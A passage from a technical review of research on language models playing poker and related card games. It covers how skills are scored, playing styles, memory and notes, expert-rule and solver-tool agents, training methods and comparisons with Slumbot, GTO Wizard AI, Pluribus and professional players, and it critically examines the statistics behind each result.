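To score bet sizing, a program sorts a model's bets into seven ranges, from less than a quarter of the pot to more than one and a half pots, and compares the proportions with published solver results. Half of the score for reading opponents measures how differently the model acts when different opponents are in the hand. The other half comes from three language models that check whether its reasoning names an opponent's habit and adjusts to it.

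The bluffing score shows how unreliable such measures can be. Grok came first with 0.83, but it made only six bluffs, four of which succeeded. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%. Singla and colleagues require 20 bluffs for full confidence in this score. The formula also rewards successful bluffs but not bluffing at the right frequency, so a model that rarely bluffs can still come first. Bluffs made up 5.5% of Grok's bets and raises after the flop, whereas at equilibrium a third of pot-sized bets on the river should be bluffs.

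The paper states that the bluffing judge came from a model family with no player in the tournament, but it names GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, and GPT-5.4 was one of the players.

Singla and colleagues attribute Claude's profit to its even set of skills, with no weakness for opponents to exploit repeatedly. But three of the other six models had more even scores than Claude. Kimi's result fits the explanation better. It lost the most chips, and it scored only 0.36 for bet sizing and 0.26 for adjusting to its position.

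Across the seven models, the rank correlation between average skill and chips is 0.57 (p = 0.18), but seven models are too few to show whether the two rankings really agree. Claude and Grok also have similar average scores, and giving all nine skills equal weight is an arbitrary choice. Two of the skills, composure and adaptability, hardly differed between models.

### Playing styles

Measuring a model's style takes far fewer hands than measuring its profit. One measure of style is VPIP ("voluntarily put money in pot"), the share of hands a player enters by choice before the flop. In Poker Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest VPIP, 14.8%, and GPT-5.4 the highest, 32.0%. If both models played all 1,000 hands, that difference is about nine standard errors, but the same hands are too few to tell which model is more profitable.

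Rong and colleagues tested six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro. They first filled all six seats with copies of one model, for 30 blocks of 100 hands each, then ran another 30 blocks with one copy of each model at the table. Stacks were 100 big blinds. The prompt described the current situation but omitted the sequence of bets and any record of earlier hands.

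GPT-5.4 again entered the most hands, about 45% when it played against copies of itself, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the most cautious. The two studies used different prompts, blinds and opponents, so this is good evidence that a model keeps a characteristic style from table to table.

At the mixed table, four models played much as they had before. GPT-5.4 entered even more hands and Gemini even fewer, which Rong and colleagues compare to social polarisation. But the models saw no earlier hands, so they could not have recognised their opponents' habits. A simpler explanation is that they faced different situations than they had against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 was now among tighter players, so everyone before it would fold more often, while Gemini would face more raises.

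GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands at the mixed table and Gemini won 8%. But winning more hands doesn't necessarily mean winning more chips, and Rong and colleagues report average profit only for the hands a model won. They do not use these figures to rank the models' skill.

No single style does best across the studies. According to Vals AI, GPT-5.2 played many hands with steady aggression, DeepSeek V3.2 chose fewer hands and bet them heavily, and Gemini 3 Flash reached third place by playing cautiously. In Poker Arena, Grok bet or raised 3.3 times for every call and came second, while Kimi did so 0.7 times and came last. The clearest mistake was entering too many hands. Llama 4 did this in PokerBattle and lost everything. Llama 4 Maverick did it in Vals AI's games, where it also rarely bet, often folded after putting chips in, and seldom won at the showdown.

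Rong and colleagues also raised the big blind in steps from 10 to 200 chips while keeping stacks at 1,000, so a stack fell from 100 big blinds to 5. Claude responded most strongly, with the share of hands it entered falling by about 5 percentage points at each step. Gemini hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 cut back on raising more than on entering hands. In a second experiment, only one player had a short stack, and most models again became more cautious.

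Rong and colleagues treat this caution as a response to higher risk, but it is not necessarily good poker. Higher blinds make it more expensive to enter a pot, but they also increase the chips already in it. Strong players with only five big blinds usually go all-in or fold, so it was probably a mistake for GPT-5.4 to increasingly enter without raising.

### What memory adds

Poker Arena gives each model three layers of memory. The first contains the current hand, including the betting and the model's earlier reasoning. The second is a notebook of up to 16,000 characters, which the model may update after each hand. The third carries notes from one session to the next. In the main tournament, every session began with an empty notebook.

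Singla and colleagues tested the third layer separately. Three models played ten sessions of ten hands starting with notes from an earlier tournament, then ten sessions with the same cards and an empty notebook. The results are in chips per session:

| Model | With earlier notes | Without them | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | −36 to +265 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | −244 to +25 |
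| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | −93 to +8 |

The notes appeared to help GPT-5.4 and hurt Kimi, but every interval includes zero. Claude's loss is statistically the strongest of the three results because its sessions varied less, although Singla and colleagues describe Claude as roughly unaffected. They suggest that GPT-5.4 used the notes as a helpful starting point and that Kimi relied on them too heavily, but the experiment can't test that explanation. About 30 sessions would probably be enough to confirm effects this large, if they are real.

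The notes may also have been misleading. Singla and colleagues identify each opponent only by an alias that stays fixed within a session. If the aliases change between sessions, an accurate note about one player could refer to a different player in the next session.

Lin and Hou report a much clearer effect. They ran 20 sessions of 100 hands, half with notes and half without, and varied whether the agents received advice on poker strategy. Agents with notes soon labelled their opponents "aggressive" or "tight", and within about 15 hands many were predicting what an opponent would do in particular situations. Some also considered what their opponents thought of them. On a scale measuring the sophistication of this reasoning, agents with notes usually reached at least level 3, while agents without them always scored 0.

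The contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because language models assigned the levels by reading the agents' notes, and the agents without memory were not allowed to write any. About 55% of the 56 labels in the notes correctly described the opponent's actual tendency, which is no better than chance. All three players were the same model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

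There is good evidence that notes changed how the agents played. Agents with notes followed a standard tight-aggressive strategy in 67% of their decisions before the flop, compared with 79% for agents without them. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as agents exploiting particular opponents. The evidence that notes improved play is weak. The gap between the richest and poorest player doubled with notes, but it varied so much between sessions that the increase could be luck (p = 0.15).

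Copies of the same model at one table can create another problem by sharing information without any agreement to do so. Dewey and colleagues seated two copies of o3 with their program Solly in three-player Liar's Poker. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds and the other lost 12. Each copy's bids closely reflected its hand, and each treated the other's bids as reliable.

In the same games, o3's reasoning showed no sign of looking for habits in earlier rounds. The PokerBattle models, which received statistics on their opponents, often cited them, but Livschitz found that the models overreacted to small samples and rarely used the cards shown at the end of a hand. An ordinary player who re-raises 10% of the time has an 8% chance of re-raising at least twice in five opportunities, and so wrongly appearing aggressive. With eight such opponents, the chance that at least one appears aggressive in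 this way is about 49%. A model facing more opponents will therefore see more misleading patterns, and needs to see more hands before acting on one.

### How many players are really in the hand

Dewey and colleagues object that many hold'em hands soon come down to two players, and their objection applies to these tests too. They prefer Liar's Poker, in which everyone stays involved until the end.

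The VPIP figures give a rough check. Adding up the rates of all the players at a table gives the average number who enter a hand by choice:

| Table | Seats | VPIP | Average number entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Hou | 3 | 35–36% | 1.1 |
| *Interactive Benchmarks* | 6 | 9–24% | 0.7–1.3 |
| Rong and colleagues, six copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | about 21% | 1.2 |
| Rong and colleagues, mixed | 6 | 16–53% | 1.9 |
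| Rong and colleagues, six copies of GPT-5.4 | 6 | about 43% | 2.6 |
| Singla and colleagues | 7 | 15–32% | 1.6–1.9 |

The rates for Rong and colleagues are estimates, calculated by dividing the share of all hands a model won by its win rate in the hands it entered. The big blind can also see the flop for free if nobody raises, so sometimes one more player sees it.

These figures largely support the objection. At most of these tables, an average of fewer than two players chose to enter each hand. But three or more players could still have entered many hands. If the models had entered independently of one another, three or more would have done so in about 28% of hands at the mixed table, about 10% at the all-Gemini table and just over half at the all-GPT table. These are rough estimates because players respond to one another, but Rong and colleagues have published their hand records, which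 would allow an exact count.

One of their published hands shows why the extra players matter. Four players saw a flop of the queen of spades, the jack of hearts and the two of hearts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 held the queen of hearts and nine of clubs. GPT-5.4 bet 30, MiMo called, Claude raised to 90, and all three opponents called. The turn was the jack of spades. GPT-5.4 bet 280 into a pot of 400 and MiMo folded, so Claude had to decide with Qwen still to act.

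Claude had to call 280 chips to win a pot of 680, so it needed to win at least 29% of the time. Suppose GPT-5.4 and Qwen each held a better hand half the time, independently of each other. If nobody bet again, Claude would be ahead of both only 25% of the time and should fold. If GPT-5.4 were the only opponent left, Claude would be ahead half the time and should call. Claude folded, and so did Qwen.

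Even when a hand ends with two players, the other players have usually affected it. The first player to act before the flop at a six-player table has to consider five possible opponents, while the last to act knows what most of the others have done. The objection is therefore strongest for the later rounds. None of these studies scores hands with three or more players separately, so a model could play them poorly and still do well overall.

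### Long records and small samples

These studies provide little evidence on how well models use the betting history. When Claude folded its queen, its prompt showed the pot and everyone's stacks but not who had bet or raised on the flop. Claude couldn't see directly that three players had called its own raise, which is important evidence about their hands. The prompt in *Interactive Benchmarks* contained only a short list of recent actions. Nobody has yet tested the same models at a larger table with and without the full betting history to measure how much it helps them.

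Long records, such as those in Vals AI's games, create a different difficulty, because a model must track what has changed. In one published hand, a model with a pair of aces started with 209 chips and put in 120 before the flop, which left 89. It then bet 150 and reasoned that it would have 59 left, as if it still had all 209. It still made the largest profit of any model with those cards. Livschitz similarly found that some PokerBattle models misread their own cards or the size of a bet and then based a plan on the mistake. These errors may have little to do with the length of the record, since GPT-5.3 also misread cards when it saw only the current hand.

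Larger samples could settle many of these questions. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand, detecting a difference of 10 bb/100 between two models at the 95% level takes about 77,000 hands per model. With 5,000 hands per model, the margin of error on that difference is ±39 bb/100. These studies can therefore identify a very weak player such as Llama 4, but they cannot rank the models in the middle or measure a modest benefit from memory.

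Cheaper models may be affordable to test. DeepSeek V3.2 cost 1.35 cents per hand in Vals AI's games, so running it for 77,000 hands would cost about $1,040. The evaluator would also have to pay for its nine opponents.

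## Experiments that add expert rules, solver tools or training

A match result shows how many chips a model lost but seldom why. Researchers can test an explanation by changing one part of the agent and measuring its play again. They have given models rules written by expert players, access to a solver, and further training.

### One hand under expert rules

A frontier model can explain pot odds, bluffing and ranges correctly, but Li and colleagues think it plays badly because several of these ideas bear on any one decision and it often applies the wrong one. They call this the decision-binding problem and built PokerSkill to address it. In PokerSkill, ordinary code analyses the situation first, and the model chooses from the options the code leaves open. Experienced players among the authors wrote the rules, which include recommended actions for 12 situations before the flop and guidance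 for 23 classes of hand.

In one published hand, GPT-5.5 is in the big blind with the five and four of clubs. Its opponent raises to 2.75 big blinds. GPT-5.5 cites its table and re-raises to 9, and the opponent calls. The flop is the seven of spades, six of hearts and jack of clubs, so any three or eight would give GPT-5.5 a straight.

Before asking for an action, the code labels the situation. Here the labels say that the hand is a "strong draw", that the flop has three different suits, and that GPT-5.5 made the last raise and must act first. The labels determine which advice goes into the prompt and set an attack budget, a number for how much betting the hand can support. This draw gets 5, while in an ordinary raised pot the highest possible pair with the best side card gets 3 and the second-highest pair gets at most 1.8. Each bet uses up part of the budget, and larger bets use more. A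 similar defence budget limits how often a made hand should call.

The code then converts the labels and budget into a list of actions:

| Round | New card | Label | Budget left | Actions listed | GPT-5.5's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flop | – | Strong draw | 5 | Bet a quarter of the pot | Bets 5 into 18 |
| Turn | Six of clubs | Strong draw | 4.5 | Check | Checks |
| River | Nine of hearts | Worthless | 0.1 | Large bluff, small bet or check | Bets 21 into 28 |

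GPT-5.5 had only one listed action on the flop and one on the turn. The turn card also gave it four clubs, so 15 of the 46 unseen cards would have completed a straight or a flush. The budget still allowed a bet, but the only listed action was a check, apparently because the new six had paired the board. On the river, GPT-5.5 had missed its draws but had more than one listed action. To break even, its bluff needed the opponent to fold 43% of the time.

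### What the rules added

Li and colleagues had three models play at least 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. With the rules, GPT-5.5's result improved from −132 to −57 mbb/hand, Claude Opus 4.6's from −204 to −80, and Claude Opus 4.7's from −170 to −87. They also ran the rules without any model, always taking the first listed action. These are the results in bb/100:

| Player | Plain prompt | With the rules | Improvement |
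|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 7.5 ± 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 12.4 ± 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 8.3 ± 7.0 |
| No model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

Li and colleagues describe their margins of error as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. The table uses the more cautious reading, one standard error, throughout. On that reading, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are about 2.3 standard errors each and probably real, while the one for Opus 4.7 could be due to chance. The plain-prompt result for Opus 4.6 comes from Provost and colleagues, so that comparison combines two studies.

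### Whether the knowledge was the model's or the experts'

Li and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and needed help applying it. But the experts' tables may have supplied the knowledge instead. A program that used the tables without a model lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did with a plain prompt. In the published hand, the tables left GPT-5.5 nothing to decide on the flop and turn, and on the river it chose the first action listed. The program would therefore have made the same kind of play in all three rounds, though perhaps with a different bet size.

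Over the whole match, GPT-5.5 lost 7.5 bb/100 less than the rules alone, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. The two Claude models also did better than the rules alone, by 5.2 and 4.5 bb/100, but luck could explain either difference. Even GPT-5.5's advantage may overstate the value of its reasoning, because the rules-only baseline chooses arbitrarily, always taking the first action on an unranked list. A few more rules for ranking the actions might close part of the gap without a model.

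The experiment's code also told the model what hand it held, gave it advice and restricted its actions, and nobody has tested these changes separately. One of the mistakes that motivated the design suggests that telling the model its hand correctly could matter a great deal on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, with two more fours among the shared cards, but described its hand as a king and queen with no pair, a misreading that strategic principles would not have corrected.

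The experts' advice isn't always right either. The prompt gives the share of river bets that should be bluffs as the bet divided by the sum of the pot and the bet. For GPT-5.5's bet of 21 into 28, that is 43%, but the game-theoretic formula gives 30%. Elsewhere, the prompt correctly gives a ratio of two strong hands to every bluff for a pot-sized bet.

Wang and colleagues separated the effects of different kinds of help more carefully. They trained a small decision tree to imitate a solver on more than 250 million decisions. For each test hand, they then found other hands that the solver plays differently in the same situation, and turned the contrast into a written rule. They compared four prompts on the same eight model configurations as before, using the average gap from the solver's probabilities:

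| What the model received | Average gap |
|---|---|
| The situation and its hand | 0.211 |
| Also numerical summaries from the solver | 0.256 |
| Also the hand's path through the decision tree | 0.173 |
| Also a rule contrasting it with other hands | 0.100 |

The rule helped with the ten and nine that GPT-5.5 would have folded. It compared that hand with the jack and four of clubs, which needs the same card for a straight but is folded by the solver. In this comparison, the ten and nine had a stronger draw and a higher value, and GPT-5.5 moved towards the solver's mixture of calling and raising.

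These results give each side of the argument some support. The models did worse with the solver's numbers until they were also shown which differences mattered, so they do seem to be weak at selecting the relevant facts. But the selection came from the solver and the tree. The eight configurations also became much more alike, as one would expect if the rule largely determined their results. Their gaps ranged from 0.158 to 0.268 before the rule and from 0.086 to 0.116 after it. Wang and colleagues do not claim that their method makes a model a standalone player.

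### Asking a solver what to do

ToolPoker, which Dai and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the model a solver's answer. It plays Leduc and limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, so the answer is only whether to fold, check, call or raise.

The model writes some reasoning and then sends one query describing its cards and the betting. The reply contains the solver's recommended action, the hand's chance of winning and the likely ranges of hands. The model adds these to its reasoning and gives its final action. Dai and colleagues used a single query because errors could build up more easily across separate calls for each quantity. In Leduc, a version with several calls won an average of 0.5 chips per 100 hands against four programs, compared with about 7 for the single-call version.

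They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, in two stages. First it imitated 5,000 examples in which GPT-5-mini had written professional-sounding reasoning for a solver's actions, and a program had inserted the queries and replies. Then it practised on situations from a set of 400,000 in which a solver had played a random opponent. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the solver's action and −1 for any other, plus rewards for correct formatting and successful queries.

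The results in limit hold'em are in chips per 100 hands, with a big blind of 2 chips. The first three opponents learned by reinforcement learning, and DeepCFR is a version of CFR that uses neural networks:

| Opponent | Untrained model | With ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | −53.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN | −188 | +63.0 |
| DMC | −144 | +61.5 |
| DeepCFR | −101 | −5.0 |

Each result comes from only 100 hands, 50 deals played from both seats. If one hand has a standard deviation of 3 big blinds, 100 independent hands have a standard error of 60 chips. The improvement against all four opponents is therefore better evidence than any single result, and there could be a sizeable difference from DeepCFR despite the near-tie.

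The agent needed both access to the solver and training to follow its advice. When Dai and colleagues removed the reward for choosing the solver's action, the agent lost 54.5 chips to CFR+ in Leduc, up from 3 and almost as many as the untrained model lost.

An agent that follows the solver's advice will play almost as well as the solver, even if it doesn't understand why the action is good. A short script could send the same query and copy the answer. ToolPoker's chip results therefore measure whether the model describes the situation correctly and follows the advice, not how it reasons about hidden cards. Its written explanations scored close to the maximum of 2 for factual accuracy, but the solver had supplied the difficult facts. Such an agent could still be a useful poker tutor, since a tutor needs to give both the right action and a readable explanation.

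### Helping a solver instead

*Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026) reverses the roles by having the agent help a solver. The agent doesn't play poker itself, but simplifies the game by sorting hands into groups, called buckets, that the solver must play in the same way.

A common way to simplify poker groups hands into buckets by their average chance of winning. This can put a modest pair in the same bucket as a flush draw, although the pair will probably stay modest while the draw will become either very strong or worthless. Li and Huang instead asked GPT-5.5 to name several strategically important properties, such as how easily a hand could fall behind, and to score every hand on each from 0 to 1. A standard clustering program then used the scores to form the buckets, and CFR solved the simplified game.

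The tests used two situations on the turn in no-limit hold'em. With 100 buckets, the method's strategies were on average 62% less exploitable than those from the common method. With 20 buckets they were 28% more exploitable, because so few buckets left little room to use the extra properties. A more elaborate conventional method, which also measures how much a hand's chances vary with the last card, did better than GPT-5.5 in the 50-bucket comparison. Two weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, did worse than the common method even with 100 buckets.

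This experiment is better evidence than PokerSkill that a frontier model knows useful poker concepts, since no expert supplied the properties or the scores. GPT-5.5 also beat the simple method on a betting game that Li and Huang invented, so it was not only recalling poker advice. But the solver still calculated how to play, so the experiment does not show that GPT-5.5 could use those concepts to choose an action itself.

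### Training that changed the style more than the play

Before building ToolPoker, Dai and colleagues tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B without a solver at the table. The model first imitated 5,000 examples of a solver's actions with written reasoning. It then learned from a reward based on regret, a measure of how much better an action would have done than the current strategy. For each action a, with regret r(a), the reward was

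(r(a) − average regret of the available actions)/(their standard deviation).

If folding, calling and raising have regrets of −2, 1 and 4, their rewards are about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. The model gets feedback on every decision. Dai and colleagues compared this method with a reward based only on the hand's result, which can penalize a good call that happened to lose.

The table shows the average result in Leduc against NFSP, DQN, DMC and CFR+, in chips per 100 hands. The other columns are the judge's scores, out of 2, for the three faults described earlier:

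| Training | Chips | Reasons beyond rules of thumb | Gets the facts right | Acts as it reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −73 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Regret reward only | −59 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 |
| Imitation, then reward for results | −112 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Imitation, then regret reward | −45 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| ToolPoker | +7 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 |

Imitation nearly doubled the score for strategic reasoning, whichever reward followed it. But the model then trained on results lost more chips than the untrained model, even though its reasoning sounded like a professional's. Adding the regret reward after imitation produced the best play without a solver, but the model still lost and got many facts wrong. In one hand, it recommended a call as the solver's best action when calling was not a legal move.

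These samples are also small. If one Leduc hand has a standard deviation of 4 chips, each average has a standard error of about 20 chips. The 14-chip gain from the regret reward alone could easily be luck, but the 67-chip gap between the two models trained by imitation probably isn't. The judge's scores are more consistent, since the same pattern appears in limit hold'em.

### Learning from real games

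*PokerGPT* (2024), an early attempt to train a language model for hold'em, learned from records of real games and could play against any number of opponents. Maugin and Cazenave point out that these records came from spectators at low-stakes tables. The players' private cards were often missing, and many of the players were weak. They also quote its win of 15.8 ± 4.9 bb/100 against Slumbot over 10,000 hands. The margin of error looks too small, since unadjusted results with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand would give about ±25.

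For SpinGPT, Maugin and Cazenave used better data, 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional in three-player tournaments. These tournaments become two-player games when one player loses all their chips. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate those decisions. They then trained it to prefer a solver's highest-value action to the alternatives, using 270,000 solver hands mixed with 50,000 of the human ones so that it would not forget what it had learned.

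After the second stage, the model reproduced 79% of Maugin's exact actions, down from 80%. But the final model beat the imitation-only version by 13.2 ± 7.2 bb/100 in a two-player match of 10,000 hands with duplicate dealing. A solver could therefore improve a model trained to imitate one good player. The gain in chips is clearer than the one from regret training, but it comes from a match between two versions of the same model. Only the earlier version had played Slumbot, with the changes to its all-in bets described above.

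Like the PokerBench training data, the solver examples have gaps. They cover only play after the flop between two players, even in hands that began with three, and they reward a single action where an equilibrium player would choose randomly among several.

### Mistakes that remain

Misread cards are the easiest failure to remove, because code like PokerSkill's can identify the hand instead of the model. In ToolPoker, the model still has to describe the cards when it queries the solver. Dai and colleagues found that it sometimes described its own cards or the shared cards incorrectly, so the solver analyzed the wrong situation. At other times, the model received the right action but chose a different one. Maugin and Cazenave saw SpinGPT treat 5.11 as larger than 5.2, an error that could affect any bet size.

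PokerSkill still has difficulty planning across rounds. Its budget accounts for earlier bets but not later ones. Li and colleagues describe hands in which the model bets the flop and turn, then faces a river raise that it cannot call within its remaining budget. They also found poor bet sizes and misleading advice for hands near the boundary between two classes. For instance, a pair with a weak side card may be classed with the stronger pairs but play more like a weaker one.

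The matches against GTO Wizard AI could not show whether PokerSkill had become less predictable, because that opponent does not adapt. In the published hand, the rules allowed only a check with a strong draw on the turn. If they do the same with every such draw, an opponent would know that a bet there is never a strong draw and could fold more often. The code is public, so an opponent could look this up. The rules of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, help models with mixing. Even when the models had already picked the solver's most likely action, adding the contrast with other hands reduced the remaining gap between their probabilities and the solver's by 39%, compared with showing only the path through the tree.

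None of these changes teaches a model to recognise a particular opponent's habits, and the memory experiment in Poker Arena was too small to show whether notes can do so. There is also little evidence about games with more than two players. ToolPoker won 30.8 chips in a three-player version of Leduc against GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen model, but Leduc is a toy game and neither opponent was strong. PokerSkill has played only two-player hold'em. Maugin and Cazenave trained SpinGPT on three-player tournaments but never had it play in one.

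## Comparing language models with solvers, learned agents and people

A language model's rank among other language models is a poor guide to how it would do against a solver or a professional. To compare different kinds of players, researchers can match them against each other, match each against the same opponent, or seat one at a table full of the other kind. All three methods give results in big blinds, but the results depend on the opponents, so figures from different matches can rarely be compared directly.

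### Slumbot and GTO Wizard AI

Slumbot was the usual benchmark before GTO Wizard AI. Its creator, Eric Jackson, opened it to play against other researchers' programs in 2021. Slumbot computes its whole strategy in advance for a simplified game with a limited choice of bet sizes, while GTO Wizard AI computes its strategy during play.

Slumbot's loss to GTO Wizard AI allows a rough comparison with language models that have faced the same program. These results come from Provost and colleagues and Li and colleagues:

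| Player | Result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill's expert rules | −5.7 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Slumbot | −19.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |

With only a plain prompt, four models lost less than Slumbot, but luck could explain their leads. GPT-5.5 led by 6.2 bb/100, or 1.3 standard errors. With the expert rules, it led by 13.7 bb/100, or three standard errors, so this lead is probably real. Li and colleagues say their agents outperform Slumbot, though they acknowledge the comparison is indirect.

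An indirect comparison can mislead even without any luck. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, forfeiting the round, which always loses 1 point. Ana always plays rock. Ben plays paper nine times in ten and forfeits once in ten. An equilibrium player chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often, so against that player they average:

Ana: 0

Ben: 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.1

When Ben plays Ana, his paper beats her rock, and he averages

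0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = +0.8.

Ben scores worse than Ana against the equilibrium player but beats her easily. His forfeits are expected-value mistakes. Ana always plays rock, which is only a frequency mistake, and the equilibrium player doesn't punish it.

GPT-5.5 could therefore lose less than Slumbot to GTO Wizard AI and still lose to Slumbot, or lose more and still beat it. Provost and colleagues point out that Slumbot's limited bet sizes make it exploitable, and a language model might happen to choose sizes that Slumbot handles badly. The outcome depends on how the two strategies interact, which can't be inferred from their results against GTO Wizard AI.

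The matches also took place four years apart, with Slumbot playing 150,000 hands in 2022 and the language models about 5,000 each in 2026. GTO Wizard's developers say they keep improving their program, so the models may have faced a stronger version. If so, Slumbot would lose more today than it did in 2022, and the table underrates the models. GTO Wizard's leaderboard has a column for the program's version, which should make later comparisons easier.

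Playing Slumbot directly would avoid these problems, but its public interface has no strong correction for luck, so detecting an edge of 10 bb/100 would take about 65,000 hands, as calculated earlier. At the prices Li and colleagues report, that many hands would cost about $19,500 for GPT-5.5 and $4,500 for Claude Opus 4.7. Even after 30,000 hands, SpinGPT's winning margin over Slumbot was barely distinguishable from zero.

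### Where professionals would rank

The win rate of around 5 bb/100 that Provost and colleagues give for strong professionals doesn't belong in this table because professionals earn it against other people, many of them weaker. Entering it as +5 would imply that professionals beat GTO Wizard AI, but the researchers report no match between the two.

Four heads-up specialists lost 14.7 bb/100 to Libratus in 2017, which looks more comparable to GPT-5.5's loss of 13.2 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. These results would put GPT-5.5 near the specialists' level only if the two programs were equally hard to play against, and the specialists might have lost much less or much more to GTO Wizard AI. Provost and colleagues write that models are progressing towards professional level, which may well be true, but their test has no human results to show how close the models are.

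### Pluribus among professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested their six-player program Pluribus against people in two formats. In the first, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals each day, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million playing poker. They played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Every player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study one another's habits without knowing who was who. To encourage serious play, the researchers divided $50,000 among the professionals according to their results, paying each between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand.

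In the second format, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands this way. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Elias holds the record for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson has won six World Series of Poker events. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000.

| Match | Hands | Pluribus's advantage (bb/100) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
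|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.014 |
| – against Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| – against Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.107 |

The first match alone leaves some doubt about Pluribus's advantage, since the two-sided 95% interval, −0.1 to +9.7 bb/100, includes zero. The two formats together are convincing, because results this good would occur about two times in a thousand if Pluribus had no advantage in either.

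Each format also makes up for a weakness in the other. When Pluribus sat alone, its profit came from the whole group, and the results were too noisy to show which professionals lost. It might have won mostly from the weaker ones. When a professional faced five copies, the experiment measured that professional's own result, but the copies may have had an advantage because their strategies came from the same computation. In the ring game described earlier, players who share a plan end up evenly spaced, and a newcomer with a different plan may not fit in. Brown and Sandholm note that the copies couldn't deliberately collude, because Pluribus has no information about who its opponents are and doesn't adapt to them. The copies could still have had an accidental advantage, but Pluribus had no such help when it sat alone.

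The researchers also take the program's fairly steady results as a sign that the professionals found no weakness to exploit. The evidence for this is limited because each half of the 10,000 hands has a standard error of about 3.5 bb/100. The professionals could have improved by several big blinds per 100 hands without the change being distinguishable from chance.

Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* puts Pluribus's profit at about $5 per hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and reports that professionals considered the margin decisive. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* puts it at about $480 per 100 hands and compares it with what elite professionals win. The professionals' winnings are similar, but Pluribus was playing against elite professionals, who are much harder to beat than a professional's usual opponents.

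A language model could take Pluribus's seat, but the match would have to be far longer because researchers could usually correct the results only for luck in the cards. With only that correction, the standard error in Kim and Sandholm's analysis of the Pluribus data was 8.5 bb/100, and reducing it to 2.5 would take about 116,000 hands. The professionals each earned an average of $1 per hand, so paying five of them for that many hands would cost about $580,000.

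### Matches against learned agents

Programs are cheaper opponents than professional players. Dai and colleagues tested eight language models against four programs in each of two games, Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. NFSP and DMC use methods designed to learn games with hidden information through self-play, while DQN is a more general reinforcement-learning method. The fourth program was CFR+ in Leduc and DeepCFR in limit hold'em, where CFR+ would have needed too much computation.

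Each pair played 100 hands. These are five of the models' results, in chips:

| Model | Leduc: NFSP | Leduc: DQN | Leduc: DMC | Leduc: CFR+ | Limit: NFSP | Limit: DQN | Limit: DMC | Limit: DeepCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −143.5 | −161 | −124 | −114 | −131.5 | −232.5 | −136 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +24.5 | −18 | −18 | −25 | +6 | −53.5 | −73.5 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +41.5 | +60.5 | −22 | −24 | +43 | 0 | −24 | −205 |
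| GPT-4o | +34 | +53 | −43 | −8 | −40.5 | −45.5 | −32 | −167 |
| o4-mini | +11 | +20 | −33.5 | −8 | −105 | +111 | −58 | −117 |

The paper's text credits GPT-4o with the Leduc results that its table lists for GPT-4.1-mini. The figures here follow the table.

All eight models lost to CFR+ in Leduc and to DeepCFR in limit hold'em. Dai and colleagues conclude that sufficiently large models can still exploit programs that don't play an equilibrium strategy. That fits the results against NFSP and DQN, but all eight models also lost in both games to DMC, which isn't in the CFR family.

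In limit hold'em, four of the eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, lost more to DeepCFR than they would have lost by folding every hand. With blinds of 1 and 2 chips, a player who folds every hand loses at most 150 chips per 100 hands.

Individual results are less reliable. In limit hold'em, their standard error is about 60 chips, as in the ToolPoker tests, which is too large to rank GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and o4-mini. All three are also far behind current models, and players can't choose their bet sizes in either game.

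These opponents are also harder to reuse as benchmarks than Slumbot. NFSP is a training method, and two programs trained with it may differ greatly in strength, so a later researcher would need the same trained copy to extend the table.

### Mixed tables with six players

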